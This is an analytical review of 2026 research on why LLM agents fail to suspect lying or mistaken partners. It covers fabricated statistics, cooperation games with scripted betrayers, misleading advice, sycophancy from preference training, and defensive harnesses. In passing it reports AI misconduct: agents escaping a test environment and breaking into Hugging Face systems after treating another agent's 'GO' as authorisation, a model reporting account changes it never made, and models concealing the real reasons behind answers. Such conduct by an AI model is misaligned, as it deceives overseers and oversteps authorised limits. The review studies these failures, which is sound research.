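An agent has favoured an elaborate explanation over a lie only if it never suspected the lie or dropped its suspicion. If it thinks the scout is lying but goes north anyway, it has explained the anomaly well and then made a poor decision. Dropping a suspicion can be the right response when the agent has seen only one contradiction.

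Three studies from 2026 examined both agents' reasoning and their actions. Only one, a study of a cooperation game, includes a partner who deceives the agents on purpose. The other two show how doubts about a claim fail, and doubts about a partner's honesty may not fail the same way.

### Impossible statistics in a workplace chat

In Pradhan and Goley's workplace thread about customer retention, an analyst says a company keeps 75 percent of its customers, while three other sources put the figure between 45 and 48 percent. In the valid version of the message, the analyst reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 72 to 78 percent, based on 2,400 accounts. In the fabricated version, the interval is 74.97 to 75.03 percent, which would require a sample in the millions. The description of the method is the same in both.

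They measure how far the analyst pulls the model's estimate away from the other sources:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A model scores 0 if it follows the other sources and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. When the analyst disagreed with all the other sources, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap of the six models, scoring 0.58 with valid statistics and 0.48 with impossible ones.

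Some of this influence is reasonable, because the analyst describes a method and the boss in the chat offers only a hunch. But an impossible interval should add no influence beyond that of the method description. Across the six models, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones.

A model judge labelled each reasoning trace for whether the agent questioned the impossible figure and whether it endorsed the analyst anyway. The table gives the percentages of each model's traces in the customer-retention scenario, calculated from the published rates.

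| Model | Never questioned the figure | Questioned it but endorsed the analyst | Questioned it and did not endorse the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.6 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.3 | 18.2 | 5.5 |

For all three models, the usual failure was that doubt never appeared, although each model reliably found the flaw when it reviewed the claim alone. The gap was even wider in a public-health scenario, where the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. Opus 4.5 identified this flaw in 96 percent of its separate reviews, but questioned the figure in only 1.7 percent of its traces when it had to combine sources. In a third scenario, about advertising, the model found the flaw in only 15 percent of its reviews, so it may have said nothing in the chat simply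 because it could not see the problem.

The traces that did raise a doubt are the most relevant to whether agents favour elaborate explanations. Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and unrealistic, then adopted the analyst's figure as the most rigorous available. Sonnet 4.5 blamed overfitting or a problem with the method. Qwen 32B raised the possibility of a reporting error but continued as if there were none. OLMo 3.1 came closest to suspecting misconduct when it mentioned p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives an impressive result), but it also adopted the analyst's figure.

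The models never consider, in any of these traces, that the analyst invented the numbers. Their explanations are fairly simple, so they are poor examples of elaborate ones, but they show models looking for a fault in the analysis before suspecting the analyst. The models also paid little attention to motives. In some versions of the chat, the message made it plain that a source had a stake in the answer. This changed the analyst's influence by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for adding a valid method and statistics to a bare claim.

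### A player who keeps breaking its word

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studied deliberate deception in a four-player game called the Stag Hunt, using 720 trials with models from six families. In each round, every player broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag earns a player 10 points if all four do it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. A trial lasts five rounds, and the players can see every earlier word, choice and score.

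In some trials, the researchers replaced one player with a script that always said "stag" but always hunted hare. In others, the script still said "stag" every time but hunted hare only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining players hunted stag, in percent.

| Scripted player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
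| Hunts hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Always hunts hare | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |

El Mir and colleagues write that agents detect the betrayal within one round, yet half of them keep cooperating. That figure is too high because it includes the first round, when nobody had yet broken a promise. Over the other four rounds, players facing the constant betrayer hunted stag about 38 percent of the time. That is still a high rate, since the choice was certain to earn nothing.

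In the main set of trials, Mixtral and DeepSeek always switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. One Mixtral trace shows the agent acting on suspicion. The agent names the player who had said "stag" and hunted hare, predicts that this player will do the same again, and concludes that hare is the safe choice.

A trace from Qwen is much closer to an elaborate explanation. By round five, the scripted player had broken its word four times. Qwen noted that the player had consistently hunted hare, but suggested that its repeated cooperative messages might indicate growing trust, and hunted stag. Expecting cooperation meant assuming a change in the player's intentions that none of its choices supported, while expecting a fifth betrayal meant assuming only that it would go on as before. It is hard to tell whether Qwen dropped a suspicion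 or never formed one, because the trace describes what the player did but not why.

Qwen also mentioned the high payoff for a successful stag hunt, which could justify some persistence. An agent maximising only its own score should hunt stag if it estimates more than a 30 percent chance that all the others will, since 30 percent of 10 is 3. An estimate that high might be fair after one betrayal, but hardly after four.

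An agent could fully understand the deception by the player who hunted hare half the time and still be right to hunt stag. If the other two players always cooperated, hunting stag would earn 5 points on average and hunting hare only 3. A researcher who saw only the choices could mistake this agent for a trusting one. They could also mistake hunting hare for a response to deception. In one set of trials, GPT-4o hunted hare in the first round 8 times out of 13, before anyone had deceived it. In one trace, it gave the players' different capitalisation of words as a reason.

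The claim that agents noticed the betrayal is also less well supported for the models that kept cooperating. Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned betrayal in 88 to 92 percent of their traces, but Qwen and Llama did so in only 16 to 21 percent. These last two models may often have had no suspicion, rather than setting it aside in the hope of 10 points. However, the percentages cover every condition in the study, most of which had no scripted betrayer, so they do not show how often Qwen and Llama overlooked an actual betrayal.

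### Advice that becomes the agent's own idea

An agent can also lose track of where a claim came from. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds bad advice to tasks from six existing benchmarks. The advice is confident and plausible, usually begins with "I think", and points to something like the wrong file or the wrong cause of a bug. The rest of the task stays the same, so an agent that ignores the advice can still succeed. The simulated users are mistaken rather than lying, so the best explanation of a failed suggestion is that the user was wrong.

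All five models did worse on most benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 from 67.9 to 61.7 percent. The two drops are not quite comparable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro received advice it had generated itself, while Opus 4.8 received advice from another Gemini model.

Wu and colleagues used a model judge to find and classify the points where an agent explicitly accepted the bad advice. In every model, the most common type was accepting the advice without evaluating it, which ranged from 53.5 percent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 89.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Cases where the agent expressed doubt but still complied ranged from 2.1 percent for GPT-5.5 to 19.0 percent for Opus 4.8. As with the fabricated statistics, most failures happened before any doubt appeared.

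In customer-service tasks, by contrast, the agents recognised the problem with the user's request in about 92 percent of traces. Depending on the model, they never told the user about it in 23 to 34 percent of those traces. The agents in *Trilemma* also hid some of their doubts about colleagues, so those doubts seem absent to anyone who reads only the messages.

In software repair tasks, agents sometimes restated the user's advice as their own idea. In one task, the user suggested changing a particular method in a data-analysis library, and Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote of its "gut feeling" that the problem lay in that method. In another, it said it had initially thought of the fix the user had proposed. Wu and colleagues counted such first-person claims using a model judge and found that they more than doubled when the task contained the advice.

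If an agent remembers a partner's claim as its own hunch and the hunch fails, it has no reason to suspect the partner and will probably look for a mistake in its own work. Suspicion would then be absent because the agent confused the source of the claim, which has little to do with trust or with a weakness at finding simple explanations. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The advice began with "I think", so an agent might have copied the phrasing without confusing the source. It could also have reached the same idea by reading the code, which is why Wu and colleagues also counted such claims in runs without the advice.

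### Traces and the judges that read them

All of this evidence comes from reasoning traces, which may not reflect what drove the action. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, review earlier research in which models followed a hint in the question but left it out of their reasoning, or denied having used it when asked. A trace that never mentions lying is therefore weak evidence that the possibility of a lie did not affect the action. An agent may also write down a sensible reason for trusting its partner after something else has already determined its decision.

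Four of the models Pradhan and Goley tested could answer with reasoning switched on or off, and impossible statistics influenced them about as much as valid ones in both modes. When Opus 4.5 writes that the analyst's figure is the most rigorous, it may therefore be justifying a preference it already had. The reasoning probably did not create that preference, though it failed to correct it.

They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect a property from the internal activity of two open models. Each probe learned to tell valid from impossible statistics in one scenario and was tested on another. When the models saw a claim alone, the probes separated the two kinds with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models had to combine sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The probes would probably have scored higher if the models had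 been checking the numbers and leaving the result out of their traces. The result does not entirely rule out unstated doubts, because in one of the models a probe trained and tested only on the customer-retention scenario still recognised the impossible interval almost perfectly.

Outright contradictions between reasoning and action seem to be rare. El Mir and colleagues found 29 in 12,600 traces, including one in which DeepSeek reasoned that hunting stag was safest and then chose hare. But an agent can do what it said it would and still give the wrong reason for it.

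Model judges also make errors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* checked its judge against 100 traces that one author had labelled without seeing the judge's labels. The author thought the model questioned the analyst in 24 of them. The judge flagged 13 of these and 8 others. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the judge is conservative and that models probably raise doubts somewhat more often than reported.

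The same errors could exaggerate how often a model doubts the analyst and then endorses the claim anyway. According to the author's labels, 8 of the 21 traces the judge flagged contained no doubt, and such a trace will usually endorse the analyst. Some traces in the middle column of the table on fabricated statistics may therefore belong in the first column. The quoted traces show that models sometimes question a figure and then rely on it, but how often they do so is uncertain.

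### Changing the scenario to test a cause

Researchers can find out what drives an agent more reliably by changing the suspected cause and running the scenario again. If an agent writes that it trusts the first scout because yesterday's report was right, they can change the record so that the report was wrong. If the agent still trusts the scout, and now gives the scout's confident tone as its reason, neither stated reason is strong evidence of why it trusts the scout.

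The edit should change as little else as possible. Wu and colleagues edited real bug reports, many of which already contained the reporter's guess about the cause. They separated the facts from the guess and rewrote each report in two ways, one keeping the guess and the other replacing it with bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 77.2 percent of the bugs with the original reports, 76.6 percent with the rewrites that kept the guess, and 68.8 percent with the rewrites that gave bad advice. Rewriting alone made almost no difference, so the bad advice must have caused nearly all of the fall.

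They also told the agent exactly which piece of advice to ignore. On Terminal-Bench, this reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss from 46.7 to 3.3 percent, which again suggests that the advice caused the loss. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the same instruction raised the score above its original level, from 46.8 to 52.3 percent. Knowing that one approach is wrong apparently helps a model find the right one, so the instruction gave the model information as well as cancelling the advice. A test of suspicion could have the same problem. Telling an agent that the first scout is lying would show whether it can use that fact, but would also give it the explanation it was supposed to find.

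El Mir and colleagues give an example of a prompt edit that changes too much. In one version of the Stag Hunt, each player could see only its two neighbours' messages. Players hunted stag 35 percent of the time when the prompt disclosed this limit and every time when it didn't. The researchers conclude that agents stop cooperating because they reason about what the hidden players might intend.

That is plausible, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The prompt that disclosed the limit included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. The version that did not disclose the limit left out the number of players and hid the unseen players' past choices. The question about safety may have made the agents wary.

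### Sensitivity and threshold

Besides finding where suspicion fails, researchers need two rates to tell whether an agent suspects the right partners. The hit rate, H, is the share of lying partners that the agent accuses. The false-accusation rate, F, is the share of honest partners that it accuses. Researchers need both because an agent can catch every liar by accusing everyone, or avoid all false accusations by accusing nobody.

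Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates into two other measures. It assumes that the agent has some level of suspicion about each partner and accuses those above a threshold. Suspicion varies from case to case in a bell curve, with one curve for honest partners and another, further along, for liars. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them:

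d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0, the centre of the curve. A sensitivity of 0 means that the agent accuses liars and honest partners equally often. The agent accuses readily if its threshold is negative and reluctantly if it is positive.

In a hypothetical example, an agent accuses 80 percent of liars and 30 percent of honest partners. After researchers warn it that some partners may lie, the rates rise to 92 and 52 percent.

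| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.842 | −0.524 | 1.366 | −0.159 |
| After the warning | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1.405 | 0.050 | 1.355 | −0.728 |

The agent catches more liars after the warning because it accuses partners more readily. Its ability to tell liars from honest partners has hardly changed. Among 1,000 partners, 100 of them liars, it would catch 12 more liars than before and falsely accuse 198 more honest partners.

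The same formulas can score a model judge. If the author's labels for the 100 traces in *Trust, but Don't Verify* are correct, the judge spotted doubts with a hit rate of 0.54 and a false-alarm rate of 0.11. That gives a sensitivity of 1.36, about the same as the invented agent's, and a threshold of 0.57, which means the judge was biased against flagging doubts.

The calculation behind these measures assumes that both curves are equally wide, and it fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. For example, the models given Pradhan and Goley's review prompt could not be scored because they criticised every claim.

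Researchers also cannot tell from a single pair of rates where suspicion failed. They could narrow this down by calculating separate rates for what the agent considers, concludes and does. The figures below are again invented.

| What the agent does | With liars | With honest partners | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the possibility of a lie | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Concludes that the partner is lying | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
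| Stops relying on the partner | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.24 |

This agent readily raises the possibility of deception and assesses it fairly well, but seldom acts on its conclusion. It keeps relying on four out of five liars, so judged by its decisions alone, it would seem to trust by default.

### When a user disagrees

Basta and colleagues applied these measures to seven models under pressure from users. They asked each model a set of questions several times and kept those it answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a source. The citations were real when the user was right and fabricated otherwise, but the model could not look them up. In another condition, the user only asked the model to double-check, which showed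 how often answers changed without any argument.

In this study, a hit means that the agent yields to a user who is right, and a false alarm means that it yields to one who is wrong. A negative threshold therefore means that the agent yields readily, whereas in the scouts example it means that the agent accuses readily.

The models differed sharply in how readily they gave way to users, but only the two GPT-6 models were good at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong. Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at making this distinction, while stronger wording had little effect. Similarly, the fabricated statistics influenced models that did not check them. Basta and colleagues also told the models to change an answer only when they could verify a reason to. This mainly shifted the models' threshold for changing an answer,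 and made only one model better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after a system message had confirmed the user's identity. Five models never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers. Ministral 3B broke it mainly when users claimed authority. Ministral 8B reported changes it had not made, so a researcher who read only its replies would have counted violations that never happened. An agent that gives way in conversation may still refuse to act, perhaps because following a written rule is easier than judging who is right.

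After each conversation, Basta and colleagues also asked the models whether the user's message had changed their answer. Only that message could have prompted a model to reconsider, so a reply that gives it no role leaves out the cause. If a model's first answer was correct but it claims to have found an error in its reasoning, the conversation shows that the claim is false. Few studies of traces can check a model's stated reason this directly.

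The sensitivity scores need careful interpretation because the questions on which the user was right were, by design, those the model had got wrong. A model may give way on these questions only because it is less sure of its answers. Basta and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity as a measure of how the model behaved on these questions, not as proof that it recognises a valid correction. The scores also measure whether the model yields, not whether it suspects the user. A model that rejects a fabricated citation may think that the user is lying, that the user is honestly mistaken, or only that its own answer is better.

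## Why a plausible account may win, and what warnings and training change

Agents can often find a flaw when someone asks them to look for one, yet accept the same flawed claim in the middle of a task. The four main proposed explanations are training with mostly cooperative partners, trust learned from human text, rewards for agreeing, and reasoning that follows an early guess. Experiments support parts of each except trust learned from human text, which is conjecture. Nobody has shown that any of the four makes agents miss a partner's lies.

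### Training with cooperative partners

Anthropic suggests that models have had little exposure to partners who try to exploit them. Most applications test how well a model follows instructions, with fulfilling the user's request as its only aim. Learning whom to trust takes experience, so a model could have learned from its training text that sellers exaggerate and still not apply this when a seller writes to it.

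Robinson and colleagues describe an exchange that fits this account. It comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board they shared and set a six-minute deadline. The message looked like an instruction, and the first agent treated it as authorisation and ran the code, although the other agent had no authority to approve this.

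If the account is right, agents should judge a source accurately once they are prompted to consider its motives, and training with some dishonest partners should make them consider motives unprompted. The account would be wrong if models judged motives badly even when prompted, or if such training did not help them with new partners.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of prompting. In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommends a product and earns between nothing and $1,000 for doing so. Each model rated the speaker's trustworthiness, the incentive and the product. The researchers compared the product ratings with those of an ideal Bayesian listener who held the same views of the speaker and the incentive. For four large non-reasoning models,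 the correlation averaged between 0.79 and 0.91, so these models discounted biased recommendations much as the ideal listener would.

The results were very different for real advertisements. When three of those models rated products from 300 sponsored segments of YouTube videos, every correlation was below 0.2. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of the correlations, in the best case from about 0 to 0.31. The models also did better on short segments than on long ones.

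These results partly support Anthropic's account. The models could take motives into account, and a reminder helped. But even with the reminder they did far worse than in the simple scenarios, so lacking a disposition to think about motives was not their only problem. All of the models are now old. Wu, Liu and colleagues also did not vary the training, so they did not test whether cooperative training was the cause.

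### Trust learned from human text

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people mostly believe one another. In their writing, characters and correspondents would usually accept what they hear, and a contradiction would usually have an innocent cause. A model that learns to predict this text might therefore continue a story about two scouts with conflicting reports by giving the conflict an innocent cause.

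No study appears to have tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, a model should already be trusting before its developers train it to follow instructions, and a model trained on text containing more lies should be less trusting.

The indirect evidence on whether models inherit a habit of trust from human text is mixed. In the product scenarios, people's ratings correlated slightly better with those of the large non-reasoning models than with those of the Bayesian listener. Wu, Liu and colleagues think these models may have picked up shortcuts or biases that people use. However, the models reproduced people's habit of discounting biased advice, so they can evidently learn vigilance as well as trust from human text, which also includes fraud trials, spy novels and warnings about scams. The small Google model that accused most interviewees of lying was far more suspicious than people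 are, which is hard to explain as an inherited habit of trust.

### Rewards for agreement

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may learn to agree even with false claims, which is called sycophancy.

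Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model endorses a user's false belief 30 percent of the time before training. Every answer that endorses the belief earns a reward of 1, and every answer that corrects it earns 0. After training with β = 1, the model endorses the belief 54 percent of the time, and with β = 2 it does so 76 percent of the time. If corrections earn the reward instead, endorsement falls to 14 percent with β = 1.

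In general, training increases agreement with false beliefs if the average of e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of training, is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct. Weak training increases agreement when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Strong training can increase it even when their average reward is not higher, if a few agreeing answers earn extremely high rewards. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this difference in reward changed behaviour in every configuration they considered.

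The effect is small when a model is already sure of the answer. In the example, a model that endorsed the false belief 1 percent of the time before training would endorse it 2.7 percent of the time after training with β = 1. An agent that cannot see the north road lacks that certainty, so the effect on it need not be small.

This is the best-supported of the four mechanisms, but it concerns agreement with users, and whether the habit extends to other partners, such as a scout, is an open question. If rewards for agreement are the cause, models should become more trusting during preference training, and should probably trust a claim more from a user than from another agent. Robinson and colleagues suggest preference training as one plausible reason agents trust bad advice. Velutharambath and colleagues similarly suspect that training for alignment and helpfulness leads models to label too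 many texts truthful. Neither group compared the same model before and after that training.

People who rate answers might also prefer coherent ones. A story in which all three scouts are right may read better than an accusation or an admission that the reports conflict. This conjecture would explain a preference for elaborate explanations in particular.

### An early guess that shapes the rest

Language models write their reasoning one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If an agent's first guess is that rocks fell after the scout had passed, it may develop that story without testing it. It would then miss a lie because it never considered the possibility, even if it wasn't reluctant to suspect anyone.

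Suppose that each explanation an agent thinks of names deception with probability 0.05. If the agent produces *n* explanations independently, the chance that at least one names deception is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 14 percent for three explanations and 64 percent for twenty. An agent that stops after three would therefore usually miss the possibility.

Explanations are rarely independent, and dependence usually lowers these figures. In a hypothetical case, an agent starts by considering motives one time in ten. When it does, each explanation has a 50 percent chance of naming deception, and otherwise none does. Each explanation still has a 5 percent chance overall of naming deception, but at least one of three does so only 9 percent of the time, and at least one of twenty only 10 percent. An agent that deliberately avoided repeating itself could do better than the figures for independent explanations.

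Running many copies of a model may not help much, because copies tend to make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If the details of a case make one copy unlikely to consider deception as an explanation, the other copies will probably overlook it too.

Some experiments suggest that models settle on an answer early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model the other way, its behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new choice in its written reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment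 Boundary*, found that models usually move from passing guesses to a stable answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step. Later steps did not change the probability of that answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer, although a hard question could cause both errors.

Other results are evidence against a very early commitment. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small models worked through school mathematics problems. On the problems they eventually solved, they could give the right answer after the first step less than 5 percent of the time. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports an intermediate result. Researchers cut off a model's reasoning at different points and let the model continue. For three models, the continuations typically reached the original answer 90 percent of the time only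 once the cut came 40 to 80 percent of the way through. The share that did so jumped at the point where the model first tried out part of a solution.

The kind of task may explain the difference. A model can decide whether to use a tool without working through any steps, but it can't do a long calculation that way. Explaining why two scouts disagree needs no calculation, so an early guess could plausibly determine the model's answer. None of these experiments involved explaining a partner's behaviour.

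Researchers could test the idea by supplying the first sentence of an agent's reasoning. The sentence would blame a broken camera in some runs, an honest mistake in others and a lie in the rest, while the evidence stayed the same. If the agent reached the same conclusion whichever sentence it started from, early guesses would not be the cause. The idea also does not explain why lies would be harder to find than faults that come to mind just as rarely.

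More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In another experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made an estimate from a picture of coloured circles and then saw another player's number. They moved further towards that number when they reasoned step by step, covering more than 60 percent of the distance in three of four cases. People in the original version of the experiment moved about 35 percent of the distance.

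### Advice with a hidden aim

If agents can judge advice but don't, making them do so should help. Robinson and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence*, released in February 2026 and updated in October with newer models. They gave 24 tasks to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. In four tasks, the agent followed links to find a safe download of a pirated video game without reaching a virus. In ten, it looked for the best deal among second-hand listings that included a scam. In the other ten, it chose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw.

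GPT-5 played the advisor. It knew the correct choice each time and had secret instructions either to recommend that choice or to lead the agent away from it. Without advice, each model solved between 67 and 74 percent of the tasks on average. A malicious advisor lowered the average by 40.6 percentage points, and a helpful one raised it by 19.9. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

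The researchers then asked each model to rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models could tell good advice from bad when asked, much as Pradhan and Goley's models could spot impossible statistics in isolation. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents failed through naive trust rather than inability.

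That fits Anthropic's account well, though the request for a rating was itself a prompt to be careful. A low rating also shows only that the model thought the action was bad, not whether it believed the advisor was lying or mistaken.

The first of two interventions warned the agent that the recommendation could be "helpful or manipulative" and told it to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct. The second was a "vigilance harness", a program that separates the judgement of the advice from the advisor's arguments. It asks the model three questions in separate conversations: what action the advice recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. The harness then decides whether to follow the advice. The table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, compared with having no advisor. The last two rows are calculated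 from the published averages.

| | Malicious advisor | Helpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The warning removed less than half of the harm from bad advice but most of the benefit from good advice. The harness removed nearly all of both, so agents that used it performed almost as if they had no advisor. These averages do not support Robinson and colleagues' claim that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice.

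The harness's formula shows why. It keeps a score for the advisor's usefulness, λ, and a fixed score for the agent's own ability, τ. When the advice differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the advice only if λ is greater than τ. If λ starts at 0.5, one recommendation with a positive rating *v* raises it to

0.5 + 0.25*v*²

For an agent with τ = 0.7, λ exceeds τ only if *v* is above about 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice was 0.54, which raises λ only to 0.57. The shopping and coding tasks involved a single decision, so the advisor could not build up a record. Robinson and colleagues, however, attribute the loss mainly to the models' high baseline ability, which leaves little reason for the harness to use the advice.

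The harness's success against bad advice is consistent with either cause. The harness may help because it makes the model evaluate a claim it would otherwise have trusted, or because the model makes its own choice before the advice can shape its first guess.

### A disruptive cook

Agents that work alongside a partner can watch what it does as well as read what it writes. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had four copies of GPT-5.4 mini play a version of Overcooked, a video game about a busy kitchen. The cooks had three minutes to make and serve as many soups as they could, and they chatted as they worked. In most of the 720 episodes, one cook, Player 2, had secret instructions to disrupt the team in one of three ways:

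- A "Reneger" agreed to do one thing and did another.
- A "Misallocator" took over other cooks' jobs.
- A "Disruptor" left ingredients on inconvenient tables, which slowed everyone else down.

Each did so about 30 percent of the time. Only the Reneger clearly misled its teammates about what it was going to do.

Under the ordinary prompt, the other cooks directed a correction at Player 2 in 88 to 97 percent of the disrupted episodes. These rates are weak evidence of detection, because a cook had to address one player by name whenever the game appeared to have stalled. If a cook chose among its three teammates at random each time, six messages would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one to Player 2. A correction also didn't have to accuse Player 2 of dishonesty, so an instruction such as "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now" was enough.

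Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers only when the same message assigns blame and diagnoses the problem. At least one message both named Player 2 and described the problem in 61 percent of Reneger episodes, 54 percent of Misallocator episodes and 31 percent of Disruptor episodes. Teams clearly recovered from the Reneger, recovered less reliably from the Misallocator and hardly recovered from the Disruptor. In 64 of the 90 Disruptor episodes, the cooks repeated the same request without adding new information.

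Some problems may have been easier for the cooks both to describe and to fix, so the comparison does not prove that the wording caused the recovery. Many teams recovered from the Reneger without changing its behaviour, because in nearly half of the corrections the speaker changed its own plans. A cook can change its plans without forming a view of why Player 2 broke its word.

The Misallocator episodes come closest to showing a plausible account win. When teammates questioned Player 2, it gave replies such as "Wasn't this my job too?", and they first adjusted their own roles instead of blaming it. Confusion over roles was a simple explanation for one or two overlaps, but as the overlaps continued, the cooks increasingly told Player 2 to keep to its own job.

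Heo and colleagues also tested a stronger prompt that told the cooks to identify who was causing a problem and confront that player directly. The table shows the average number of soups.

| Player 2 | Ordinary prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams with no disruptive member made 37.5 percent fewer soups. Judging from the chat logs, the cooks appear to have mistaken ordinary variation in the work for a teammate's failure. Each unnecessary correction interrupted both the cook who wrote it and the cook who had to respond.

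It is clearer that the stronger prompt hurts cooperative teams than that it helps teams with a Misallocator or Disruptor. In a separate comparison of models, Heo and colleagues report that teams under the ordinary prompt averaged 6.3 soups with the Misallocator, 4.7 with the Disruptor and 7.4 when all members cooperated. Compared with these averages, the stronger prompt brought almost no improvement with the Misallocator or Disruptor, and it would still have reduced the cooperative teams' output by about a third.

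The prompt made no difference against the Reneger, the one cook whose words and actions openly conflicted. This counts somewhat against the idea that agents only need encouragement to be more suspicious. However, teams already coped fairly well with the Reneger, so there was less room for improvement.

### One member with the decisive fact

Trust can also be too low. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, groups of four agents discuss and vote on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, but individual members also hold facts that nobody else has, and these should tip the decision towards the right one.

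Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. The members of each group had the evidence they needed between them, and a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

A group can fail in this test because the informed member never mentions its fact, because it mentions the fact but gives way to the others, or because the others do not give the fact enough weight. The votes alone do not show which of these happened. The others wrongly distrust an honest partner only in the last case.

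If agents believed everyone, they would do well once all the facts had been stated, because every member is honest. The failures therefore suggest that agents do not trust all partners equally. A trained habit of agreement could explain the failures, since a lone member has three others to agree with. An early guess could also explain them, because the shared facts point to the wrong answer before anyone speaks.

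### Training agents to resist

If agents are credulous because of what training rewarded, different rewards should make them less credulous. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had models argue over trivia questions and used the exchanges for preference training. Some models learned only to resist bad arguments, some only to accept good ones, and some learned both. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent. The last two columns report a test in which the model answers a question, is told "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and answers again.

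| Training | Adopted misinformation | Correct at first | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.8 | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Accept only | 85.8 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Resist only | 15.1 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

The same method made the model more or less credulous depending on the examples. This supports the claim that rewards shape trust, and it suggests that practice against misleading partners can help, as Anthropic's account predicts. The model trained only to resist rarely fell for misinformation, but it answered fewer questions correctly before anyone challenged it, although this varied greatly between training runs. When half the arguments were good and half bad, it resisted too many good ones. Balanced training raised average accuracy on this mixture from 48.9 to 63.9 percent across three models.

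The balanced models learned to switch when the other answer seemed more probable than their own, largely regardless of how confidently the other side argued. This works for trivia, where a model can check the claim against information it already has. It would help much less when a scout tells a believable lie about a road the agent cannot see.

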